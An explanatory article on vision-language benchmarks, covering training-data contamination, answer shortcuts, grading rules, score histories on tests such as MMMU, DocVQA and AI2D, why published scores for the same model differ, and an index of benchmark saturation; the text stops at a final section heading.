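# Contamination and saturation in vision-language benchmarks

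## What do vision-language benchmarks measure, and how can a score mislead?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can show it a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total, or a circuit diagram and ask for the current. A vision-language benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with an answer key. Researchers ask a model every question, mark its answers and average the marks. The average that a developer or public leaderboard reports is the model's headline accuracy.

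On several well-known benchmarks, headline accuracy has risen from about 50% to near the maximum within a few generations of models. Some of the rise comes from better models, but some may come from test questions that were in the training data, and some from questions that a model can answer without the picture. Mistakes in the answer keys also distort scores, mostly near the maximum, where few other errors remain.

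### How developers build and train a VLM

The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into three parts: a visual encoder, a language model and a connector that links them. A common kind of encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers). It then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vector for a patch of red can also encode that the patch is part of a stop sign. The connector converts these vectors into a form that the language model can use alongside words.

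The language model writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If v stands for the image vectors, q for the question and t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the model computes

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v, q).

Each token of the answer depends on the image, the question and the answer so far, but the formula doesn't require the image to have much influence. If the question alone makes one answer very likely, the model can produce that answer whatever the image shows.

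Training happens in stages. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of them for a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team started with language models already trained on text alone. It first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, leaving the encoder and language model unchanged. It then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens of mixed text and image data, another trillion with longer inputs, and 100 billion with very long ones. Next came instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and good responses, here about 1.2 million of them. The last steps were distillation, where a smaller model learns from a stronger one, and reinforcement learning, where training rewards good answers.

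Test items can enter at several of these points. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, point out that the text of benchmark questions may be in the text-only pretraining data. Web pages that mix images and text can add more test items, and developers often use a benchmark's official training questions for instruction tuning. The Qwen Team's data include images from the web, more than 60 million school and undergraduate exercises, and open datasets such as COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Benchmark designers draw on the same kinds of material, and Vo notes that researchers have reused COCO-based sets for both training and evaluation. This makes it hard to rule out that Qwen3-VL was trained on any particular test, though it doesn't show that it was.

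### What an item contains and how graders mark it

An item is one test question with its image, its answer key and any answer options. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built an early benchmark of such items from 204,721 COCO photographs and 50,000 cartoon scenes. They asked paid workers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but any person could answer with the image in view. Ten other people then answered each question.

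Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, because the model picks an option and the grader compares it with the key. Open answers need a rule. The simplest is exact match, and Agrawal and colleagues used a softened version of it:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1).

A model that answers "tan" gets full marks if at least three of the ten people wrote "tan", and two thirds of a mark if two did. Before comparing answers, the grader puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. The rule works because the answers are short (89% are single words).

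Exact match is harsh on benchmarks where the model must read printed text, because an answer with one misread letter gets no credit. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) therefore introduced a tolerant string match, average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS). The grader counts the single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, divides by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from one. "STARBUCK5" for "STARBUCKS" needs one change in nine characters and scores 0.89. An answer that is too far off scores zero. The choice of rule affects the score. On *DocVQA* (2020), a benchmark of scanned documents, people scored 94.36% by exact match and 0.981 by ANLS.

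According to *ChartAgent* (2025), many widely used chart benchmarks accept any number within 5% of the correct answer. That margin is sensible for estimating the height of an unlabelled bar but far too loose for years, since 5% of 1995 is about a hundred years. *EvoChart* (2024) gives the example of 1995 and 2008, which count as the same answer under this rule. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a later benchmark, keeps the 5% margin for ordinary numbers but requires an exact match for years.

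A second AI model can also judge whether an answer agrees with the key. This allows for answers worded differently from the key, but the judge's errors affect the score. Model judges also favour their own output, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

A score also needs a floor to compare it with. Chance level is the accuracy that blind guessing would earn, which is one in k if every item has k options. If a model knows the answer to a share p of the items and guesses the rest, its expected score is

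s = p + (1 − p)/k.

A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 60% on three-option questions. Real benchmarks mix question formats, so researchers calculate or simulate the score that guessing would earn. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) report that random choice scores 23.9% on the test questions of *MMMU*, a benchmark of college-level problems that is 94% multiple choice. Always picking the most frequent option scores 25.8%. This small difference comes from a regularity in the answer key, not from the images.

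### What the splits are for

Benchmark designers usually divide their items into separate sets, or splits. Developers may train on the training split. They use the validation split to choose settings, such as the wording of the prompt, and keep the test split for the final measurement. This separation is meant to test whether a model can handle questions it has not seen before. A model that had only memorized the training answers would do badly on the test split.

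MMMU has 150 development items that serve as worked examples in the prompt, 900 validation items and 10,500 test items. Agrawal and colleagues went further and divided their test split into parts. Researchers could submit answers to one part without limit, while another part was used for the public leaderboard. A "test-reserve" part stayed hidden, and a large difference between a method's public and hidden scores suggested that its makers had tuned it to the public questions.

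That safeguard works against too many submissions, but less well against a model that has trained on much of the public internet. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay argues that the central break with the past is that evaluators no longer know or control what a model saw before the test, so a worse model may score higher because it trained more for the test. The same essay argues that benchmarks were always better at ranking models than at measuring them. Rankings on ImageNet, the leading image-recognition test of the 2010s, held up well on other datasets, but the accuracies did not. If so, there is some reason to doubt a figure such as 95% even when the model has not seen the test data.

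### Contamination, shortcuts and saturation

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items, or parts of them, in a model's training data. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, writing about text models, call training on the test split and then testing on it the worst kind. Images add a complication. Song and colleagues write an item as a text x, an image i and an answer y, and distinguish two cases:

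- Unimodal contamination: the question x, with or without its answer y, appears in the text-only training data.
- Cross-modal contamination: the question and image together, with or without the answer, appear in the image-text training data.

A developer who checks every training image against the benchmark and finds no overlap can easily overlook unimodal contamination, in which the model has learned the questions and answers as plain text.

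*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts a paraphrase, translation or reformatted version of a test item as direct contamination, just like an exact copy, if keeping the item secret would have prevented the exposure. The paper also uses "contamination" more broadly, for instance when a model finds the answers on the web during the test, which no check of training data could catch.

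Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, define an item's degree of contamination as the number of its copies in the training data times the number of passes through that data. They assume that a higher degree makes memorisation more likely, though not in strict proportion.

Training-split exposure is the milder case, in which a model has trained on a benchmark's official training questions. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) does not class this as contamination and reserves the label "cheating" for fine-tuning on the test split, whereas Song and colleagues treat both practices as sources of unfairness. They added 2,000 training questions from ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science, to the training data of a small open VLM, and its score on the test questions rose from 61.4% to 64.3%.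 The model may well have learned some science from the added questions, or only their format, but either way its score is not directly comparable with that of a model that never saw them.

Models can also gain an advantage from practising the kind of task a benchmark uses, even without seeing its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 text-only models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same computing power by about 7 points on a knowledge test and 19 on a mathematics test. When they fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each kind of task, the advantage disappeared. They do not regard such practice as malpractice, but they object that it makes one model family look better than another when the main difference is preparation. These effects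 were measured in text models and their sizes may not carry over to VLMs, but practice with a question format can plainly help VLMs too.

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer without the ability the item is meant to test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict criterion for vision benchmarks, under which a pattern is a shortcut if it makes the image unnecessary. Some shortcuts rely on general knowledge. A model asked how tall the refrigerator in a picture is can give the usual height, 150 to 180 centimetres, and often be close enough. Other shortcuts come from quirks of the test. In the depth questions of the CV-Bench benchmark, "keyboard" is the correct answer every time it appears as an option.

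Brown and colleagues accept that knowing how tall refrigerators are is a real and useful ability, but they still count it as a shortcut because the item was supposed to measure sight. That seems right for a test of vision but would be less clear for a test of general usefulness, and many benchmarks are published without specifying which of the two they are. Unlike contamination, a shortcut does not depend on leaked test data, so even a model that was not trained on the benchmark can use one.

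A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer separate them. The ceiling is the highest score a faultless model could get, and it falls below 100% when some answer keys are wrong or ambiguous. Sampling error makes close scores even harder to separate. On 900 items, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points in each direction, so a half-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Saturation comes in degrees, and researchers have proposed a numerical index for it. Both real progress and leaked answers can cause it.

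### One item, four ways to get it right

In an invented benchmark item, the image shows a city street with a round speed-limit sign, and the question is "What is the speed limit on this city street, in km/h?" The options are 30, 50 and 80, and the correct answer is 50.

A model can answer the speed limit question correctly by reading the sign, which is the skill the item is meant to test. It can also ignore the sign and answer 50, because the question mentions a city street and 50 is the usual limit in towns in many countries. Or it can choose the middle number, because people who write wrong answers for a numerical question often put one below the true value and one above it, which makes the middle number correct more often than chance. The item may also have been in the model's training data, on a web page that published the benchmark with its answer key, so the model can reproduce the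 memorized answer.

All four earn the same mark. They come apart only when someone changes the item:

| How the model arrives at 50 | Original item | Sign altered to read 30 | Image withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sign | Right | Answers 30, right | Has to guess |
| Knows the usual limit | Right | Answers 50, wrong | Answers 50, right |
| Picks the middle option | Right | Answers 50, wrong | Answers 50, right |
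| Remembers the published answer | Right | Answers 50, wrong | Answers 50 if the question alone brings it back |

The RealWorldQA benchmark includes a speed-limit question with the options 25, 35 and 45. Park and colleagues generated a new version of its photograph with a different number on the sign, so that the old answer became wrong.

Averaging over many items also hides whether a model read the images or memorized the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 three-option questions about signs in photographs. One model reads 850 of the signs and guesses on the other 150, getting about 50 right. Another reads only 550, has memorized the answers to 300 more, and also guesses on the remaining 150. Both score about 90%. On new photographs, where neither has memorized any answers, the first would still score about 90% and the second about 70%.

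Angulo and colleagues compare contamination to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had seen the answer key. An examiner can find out who had access to the key, but an outsider usually cannot find out whether a commercial model was trained on the test answers, because its training data are secret. Leaderboards publish only the model's name and score.

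## How fast have headline accuracies risen, and which have reached the high nineties?

Two of eight long-established vision-language benchmarks, AI2D (science diagrams) and DocVQA (scanned documents), have best scores above 95%. Two published tables list AI2D scores for the same model that differ by more than four points. The best scores on ScienceQA, ChartQA and MMBench are in the low to mid nineties, and the best on MathVista is almost exactly 90%. The best score on MMMU rose from 59% in 2023 to about 87% by February 2026.

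### Eight score histories

Most of the recent scores below come from two sources. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare their own open models with commercial and open rivals in *Molmo2*. *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement from February 2026, has a similar table for the company's new model. Most of the earlier scores are for Molmo-72B, an open model from 2024 that is included in the *Molmo2* comparison.

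| Benchmark (release) | Material | Earlier score | Best score in a 2026 table | Errors removed | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (2016) | School science diagrams | 96.3% (Molmo-72B, 2024) | 98.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 65% | Clark and colleagues |
| VQA v2 (2017) | Everyday photographs | 86.5% (Molmo-72B, 2024) | 87.0% (Molmo2-8B) | 4% | Clark and colleagues |
| DocVQA (2020) | Scanned documents | 93.5% (Molmo-72B, 2024) | 96.1% (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 40% | Clark and colleagues |
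| ChartQA (2022) | Charts | 87.3% (Molmo-72B, 2024) | 94.1% (Keye-VL-1.5-8B) | 54% | Clark and colleagues |
| ScienceQA (2022) | School science questions | 92% (CogVLM, 2023) | – | – | – |
| MMBench (2023) | Mixed test of 20 abilities | – | 94.2% (Kimi K2.5) | – | Alibaba Cloud |
| MathVista (2023) | Mathematics with figures | 58.6% (Molmo-72B, 2024) | 90.3% (Qwen3.5-397B) | 77% | Alibaba Cloud |
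| MMMU (2023) | College problems | 59% (Gemini Ultra, 2023) | 87.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 69% | Alibaba Cloud |

The share of errors removed is

(new score − old score) / (100 − old score).

Accuracy on MMMU has risen from 59% to 87.2%, closing 69% of the gap to 100%. This figure understates progress wherever the answer key contains mistakes, because it assumes that 100% is attainable.

The largest gains are on MathVista and MMMU, which demand the most reasoning. The MathVista gain somewhat overstates the field's progress, because Molmo-72B was weaker at math than the best commercial models of 2024. Scores on documents and diagrams had much less room to rise, since Molmo-72B already scored above 90% on both.

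How long a benchmark took to reach 90% is harder to establish, because a score is known only once someone publishes it, so the times here are upper limits. ScienceQA took less than two years, since Yue and colleagues mention in November 2023 that CogVLM had scored 92% on its image questions. MMBench and MathVista took under three years, ChartQA about three, DocVQA four and AI2D eight. These times don't show that newer benchmarks reach 90% sooner, because a test released in 2023 could not have taken eight years by 2026. MMMU had not reached 90% in these tables 27 months after its release, and VQA v2 hasn't after about nine years.

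MolmoE-1B, a small open model from 2024, scores 83.9% on VQA v2, above GPT-5 at 79.7% and Gemini 3 Pro at 74.1%. Yet it is far weaker on MMMU, where it scores 34.9% and Gemini 3 Pro scores 85.2%. The marking rule probably explains its lead on VQA v2, because it rewards only the annotators' short answers. If most annotators wrote "couch", a model that answers "a brown leather sofa" scores zero. Models trained on this kind of question learn the expected wording. A low score on VQA v2 may therefore reflect how a model phrases its answers, and the benchmark's long plateau is poor evidence that models still struggle with everyday photographs.

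DocVQA shows a milder version of the same reversal. Gemini 3 Pro scores 87.1% and GPT-5 88.9%, well behind the 95.3% of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop. DocVQA has 39,463 official training questions, according to *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026). Training on them would teach a model the expected length and format of answers.

### Which scores are really in the high nineties?

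The 98.7% on AI2D is the highest score in the table and the least certain. Clark and colleagues report it for Gemini 3 Pro, and 97.1% for GPT-5. In Alibaba Cloud's table, Gemini 3 Pro scores 94.1%, the highest score there, and GPT-5.2, a later model than GPT-5, scores 92.2%. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate is more than four times as high in Alibaba Cloud's table (5.9% against 1.3%), and chance is unlikely to explain the gap because AI2D has more than 15,000 questions. The two teams probably presented the diagrams or marked the answers differently, but neither team explains the gap.

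DocVQA has a stronger claim to have reached the high nineties. Its test split has 5,188 questions, which keeps the sampling error to about half a point, and several small open models score between 94% and 96%. Qwen3-VL-8B has the highest score in the table, at 96.1%. If that score comes from the tolerant string match, it is still two points below the human score of 98.1% on the same measure.

CountBench, which tests counting objects in pictures, has the best-supported score in the high nineties, because two tables roughly agree on it. Gemini 3 Pro scores 97.3% in Alibaba Cloud's table and 96.1% in Clark and colleagues' table. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, also reports a score of 97.0% on the diagnostic test "VLMs are blind" in its own table for a small Qwen3.5 model. GPT-5 mini scores 75.8% in the same table.

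On V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs, Qwen3.5 reaches the high nineties only when it can write and run code. It scores 95.8% with code and 91.1% without.

ChartQA, at 94.1%, and MMBench, at 94.2%, are slightly below the high nineties. MathVista is at 90.3%, but most developers use a reduced version with 1,000 questions. The margin of error is therefore nearly two points in each direction, so the score is too imprecise to show whether the model's accuracy is above or below 90%.

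### MMMU from 2023 to 2026

MMMU has the best-documented history of the eight, partly because its designers tested people as well as models. Yue and colleagues wanted problems that require both college-level knowledge and sight. More than 50 university students collected about 13,000 from textbooks, lecture materials and websites, and wrote some themselves. The team asked the students to prefer questions whose answers were not printed alongside, such as those with solutions at the back of the book, to reduce the risk that models had already learned the two together. It then removed duplicates and the easiest tenth of the problems.

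The remaining 11,550 problems cover 30 subjects, grouped into art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering. The team left out law and linguistics because too few problems in those subjects need a picture. The images include chemical structures, sheet music, medical scans and technical drawings, and often appear in the middle of the question text.

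When MMMU came out in November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the test split and Google's Gemini Ultra 59%. The best open models scored about 34%, ten points above random choice. GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 76.1% on the problems the designers had rated easy to 31.2% on the hard ones, and from 76.3% in the humanities and social sciences to 41.7% in engineering.

Expert annotators examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes on MMMU. They attributed 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. The last two categories make up more than half of the mistakes and have little to do with vision. A better language model could have fixed many of them with the same image encoder, so a rise in MMMU scores is weak evidence of better vision.

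Scores rose quickly from there. On the validation split, GPT-4V scored 56.8%, and GPT-4o reached 69.1% in 2024. Clark and colleagues list two 2025 models, GPT-5 at 81.8% and Gemini 3 Pro at 85.2%. Alibaba Cloud reports 87.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 86.7% for GPT-5.2 and 85.0% for its own open-weight model, Qwen3.5. In a little over two years, the best open models rose from about 34% to close to the best commercial scores.

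On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard from an independent testing company, with 90.64%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 89.88%. Vals AI has since archived the leaderboard because it considers the test saturated, and no longer runs it on new releases. It says the leading models have slightly surpassed the best human experts, who scored 88.6%.

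That comparison is inexact because Vals AI used a four-option form of MMMU-Pro, a successor designed to be harder, with about 1,700 questions, whereas the human scores come from the 900 validation questions of the original MMMU. Nobody has shown that the same people would get 88.6% on the newer set. However, Gemini 3 Pro scores almost the same on both, 87.5% in Vals AI's test and 87.2% on the original, so Claude Fable 5.1 would plausibly pass 88.6% on the original as well.

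The leaderboard also shows that progress has slowed. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 64.0%, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.5%. Models eliminated 65% of the errors in those 15 months, but only another quarter in the next ten. The slowdown may be due to hard questions or wrong answer keys, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### What the human experts' scores mean

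The experts in MMMU were 90 college seniors, three for each subject. Each student answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject and could use textbooks but not search the web. Yue and colleagues report accuracies of 76.2% for the worst experts, 82.6% for the middle ones and 88.6% for the best.

With three students per subject and three human scores, the "best" figure is most likely an average over the top student in each subject. If so, luck explains much of the spread. Suppose that all the students were equally able and had an 82.6% chance of getting any question right. On 30 questions their scores would then scatter with a standard deviation of

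√(0.826 × 0.174 / 30) ≈ 6.9 points.

The luckiest of three such students would on average score 5.9 points above the mean, or 88.5%, and the unluckiest 5.9 points below it, or 76.7%. These are almost exactly the published figures. The calculation is rough, since real students differ in ability and real questions in difficulty, but it suggests that 88.6% is not the level of an especially gifted group.

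The middle score of 82.6% is a more reliable comparison, and Gemini 3 Pro had passed it by the end of 2025, two years after the benchmark appeared. Even passing that score shows only that the model does better than a final-year student with a textbook. Yue and colleagues themselves caution that MMMU can't establish whether a model matches the top tenth of skilled adults.

### Why two scores for one benchmark may not be comparable

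Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark often differ by several points and occasionally by far more.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | MMMU | 44.7% | 51.1% | Test or validation split |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | MMMU-Pro, four options | 71.5% | 75.1% | Reasoning off or on |
| Qwen3.8-27B | BabyVision | 65.7% | 85.6% | Without or with a code tool |
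| GPT-5.2 | MMMU | 83.7% | 86.7% | Published by ByteDance or by Alibaba |
| GPT-5.2 | DynaMath | 70.1% | 86.8% | Published by ByteDance or by Alibaba |

Researchers must submit their answers to a marking server to get an MMMU test score. Yue, Ni and colleagues announced the server in December 2023 on the project's web page, *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*. The 900 validation questions are more convenient, and *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) uses them as the standard choice.

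Validation splits tend to give higher scores than test splits. Yue and colleagues list both scores for seven models whose developers supplied the results, and all seven did better on validation, by 4.3 to 6.4 points. For the ten models not marked as developer-supplied, the difference ranged from −2.2 to 3.0 points, and for GPT-4V it was 1.1. Developers may have chosen prompts or training settings by their validation score. Validation and test scores do not belong in the same trend. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, describes MMMU's early rise as one from 55.7% to 69.1%, but the first figure is from the test split and the second from validation. On validation alone, the rise is from 56.8% to 69.1%.

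**Reasoning effort.** Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can switch this off or limit it. Vals AI tested several models with and without reasoning. It added 1.3 points for one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.4 for Grok 4 Fast.

In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the score on MMMU-Pro rises from 49.7% for Gemma 3 to 76.9% for Gemma 4, and the score on MATH-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with figures, rises from 46.0% to 85.6%. These are large gains for two models of similar size, but Gemma 4 reasons before answering and Gemma 3 does not, so the gains combine better training with more computation per question. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between the two models, since reasoning is part of the product, but it is weaker evidence of how much visual perception has improved.

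A VLM converts an image into a limited number of tokens, and too few tokens can make small print unreadable. Gemma 4 can use between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image, and Google DeepMind's main table uses the maximum. The older Gemma 3 benefits from a method that also gives it enlarged crops of the image.

Models can score higher with a code tool, because they can write programs that crop, magnify or measure the image. Qwen reports scores with and without the tool for Qwen3.8-27B, a model from August 2026. The tool adds 20 points on BabyVision, a test of basic visual reasoning, and 6.5 points on CharXiv, a test of scientific charts, where the score rises from 83.7% to 90.2%. A table that shows one model with the tool and another without it can easily reverse their order.

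In Qwen's MathVision table, the score for Qwen3.8-27B comes from one fixed prompt, while the score for most of its rivals is the higher of two results from different prompts. This slightly favours the rivals. Qwen also corrected some wrong answers in the MathVision and CharXiv answer keys before computing the scores, so the scores on these benchmarks aren't directly comparable with older ones.

Reported scores on DynaMath, another mathematics test, differ too much for prompts to explain the gap. ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's parent company, reports 70.1% for GPT-5.2 and 63.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, while Alibaba Cloud reports 86.8% and 85.1%. DynaMath asks each question in several variants, and a grader can either average over the variants or give credit only when the model gets all of them right. The two companies probably used different rules. GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by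 less than seven points in both tables, but comparing Alibaba's score for GPT-5.2 with ByteDance's score for Gemini 3 Pro would show a lead of 23.5 points.

Developers have an interest in good scores and can choose settings that suit their model, but they also know how to run it properly, which an outsider may not. Vals AI, an independent tester, gives every model the same prompt, allows 16,384 tokens of output for models that reason and 8,192 for the rest, and estimates its statistical error at about one point. Yet its table puts Qwen 3.5 Plus last with 22.8%, which is lower than blind guessing would score on four-option questions. Alibaba Cloud reports 79.0% on MMMU-Pro for the open version of the same model. Lack of ability would not put a competent model below chance, so it is more likely that the answers were cut off at the length limit or that the grading program failed to find them.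 Independent tests remove one source of bias, but an isolated bad result may reflect the set-up more than the model.

Alibaba's and ByteDance's tables agree much more closely on MMMU than on DynaMath. Their MMMU scores differ by 0.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.0 for GPT-5.2. With 900 questions, three points equals 27 answers. Rankings that depend on a gap of this size are unreliable, including the order of the top three or four models on MMMU in early 2026.

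Some websites collect scores from many announcements without checking that the conditions match. LLM Stats has three separate pages for the validation split of MMMU, apparently because it treats three spellings of the name as three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 leads the 4 models on *MMMU (validation)* with 80.7%, Qwen3 VL 32B Thinking leads the 11 on *MMMU (val)* with 78.1%, and the larger Qwen3 VL 235B leads the 4 on *MMMUval* with 80.6%. All three scores are well below the 87.2% that Alibaba Cloud lists for Gemini 3 Pro. Such pages are useful for finding out that a score exists, but the score itself has to come from whoever ran the test.

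Clark and colleagues face a similar problem on a smaller scale. They used scores published by each model's developer where they could, then the best scores reported elsewhere, and ran the remaining tests themselves. They warn that details such as the prompt are sometimes secret and that readers should interpret the results carefully. Differences in such details could be why Qwen3-VL-8B scores 85.7% in the AI2D column, lower than the older Molmo-72B at 96.3%.

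### Developers have stopped reporting the older tests

Published scores for most of the eight benchmarks become scarce in early 2026. Alibaba's February table still included MMMU, MathVista, MMBench and AI2D. Qwen's table for Qwen3.8-27B, published six months later, omits all four, and much of it covers tests in which the model operates a computer, a browser or a phone. Google DeepMind's main vision table from July 2026 includes MMMU-Pro but not MMMU, DocVQA, ChartQA or AI2D. ScienceQA was already absent from the Molmo2 and Qwen3.5 comparisons.

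The best scores in the first table are therefore mostly from models released in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 and other recent models would probably do better on several of these tests, and a model may well have passed 90% on MMMU without anyone publishing the result. Developers have little reason to run a test on which their new model can gain two points at most. But when they drop it, outsiders lose their longest series of scores for comparing new models with old ones.

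## When is a benchmark saturated, and where is its real ceiling?

Whether a small gap between two scores near the top is meaningful depends mostly on how many items the benchmark has. The highest score a model can earn without matching wrong answers in the key depends on how many of the key's answers are right.

### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. In both, the best models' scores are statistically alike, but a saturated benchmark has scores near its apparent ceiling, while a stagnated one has scores still well below it. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model pulls ahead. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in conference slides with the same title, give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as an example. Neither definition uses human performance,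 because two models can both beat people and still differ measurably from each other.

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a leaderboard and ask whether the gap between the first and the fifth is large compared with the noise. The noise in a score s, written as a fraction, is its standard error:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff), where n_eff = n^α.

Here n is the number of items. With α = 1 this is the textbook formula, which estimates how much a score would vary if the designers drew a new set of similar questions. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5 instead, so a test with 900 items counts as if it had 30. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size.

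The rest of the calculation is

SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²).

R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, measured in standard errors. The saturation index S equals 1 when there is no gap and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call S high at 0.7 or more and very high at 0.9 or more.

Suppose a benchmark has 900 items, the best model scores 90%, and the fifth-best scores 88%. These figures are close to MMMU's in early 2026.

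| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 30 | 900 |
| Standard error of the gap | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| R | 0.25 | 1.36 |
| S | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Saturation | Very high | Low |

The same scores can therefore show very high or low saturation, depending on a setting that has no single correct value. An ordinary 95% test uses every item (α = 1) and counts two scores as different if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 2.9 points here. The two-point gap is not significant by that test, even though an index of 0.16 seems low enough to suggest that the models are well separated. A gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors gives an S of only 0.02, so with α = 1, any index above 0.02 means that the difference between the first and fifth models is not significant.

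With α = 0.5, the index errs in the other direction. If the best model scores 90% on 900 items, the index doesn't drop below 0.7 until the fifth-best model is more than five points behind, a gap that an ordinary statistical test would easily detect. Akhtar and colleagues work through five examples that show how much the two approaches can differ. The last column repeats their calculation with α = 1.

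| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | S (α = 0.5) | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 8.7 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, counts as highly saturated on the index, although an ordinary statistical test separates its first and fifth models. With α = 0.5, even the 11-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general exam, is only 1.2 standard errors. So the index is better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for deciding whether two models differ.

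Using the full item count only partly fixes the problem, because comparing the first of five models with the last selects the two extremes. If all five were equally good and their errors were independent, the first and last would still differ by about 1.6 standard errors on average by chance, which gives an S of about 0.07.

A better test would compare the models item by item, since they all answer the same items. Suppose the model with 90% is right on 30 items that the other gets wrong, and wrong on 12 that the other gets right. The difference is then 18/√(30 + 12) ≈ 2.8 standard errors, which is convincing. If the numbers are 60 and 42, the scores are still 90% and 88%, but the difference is only 1.8 standard errors. This calculation requires each model's answer to each item. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, point out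 that every evaluation produces these answers, but leaderboards reduce them to one score and discard them.

### Which benchmarks saturate?

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks. They deliberately excluded tests with images, so their counts don't directly apply to vision-language benchmarks, although the formulas work for any test whose answers are marked right or wrong.

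Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. These counts depend heavily on α. When Akhtar and colleagues changed it from 0.5 to 1, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The ranking of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The conclusion that saturation is common is therefore safer than the specific figure of 48%.

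Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a modest trend that is not statistically significant by itself. Popularity, measured by citations, had no clear effect once they accounted for age. They suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test, but they can't tell from their data whether this is the cause.

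Larger tests were less saturated, but the formula produces part of this result automatically. If the test in the example had 90,000 items instead of 900 and the models still scored 90% and 88%, S would fall from 0.94 to 0.54. Adding items is still worthwhile because it makes the measurement more precise, but the correlation between size and saturation isn't independent evidence that large tests last longer.

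The most surprising finding is that private test sets brought no detectable benefit, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks are unsaturated, four chosen at random will all be unsaturated one time in sixteen, so even four unsaturated private benchmarks would have been weak evidence that privacy helps. Akhtar and Reuel nevertheless list the protective effect of private tests among the myths that their study refutes, although the data are consistent with both no effect and a fairly large one.

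The data are better for answer formats, where the 28 benchmarks with closed formats, such as multiple choice, were about as saturated as the 31 with open answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The 40 with documented faults, such as leaked items or wrong answer keys, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also almost two years older on average, and people have had more time to find faults in older tests.

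### Wrong and ambiguous keys lower the ceiling

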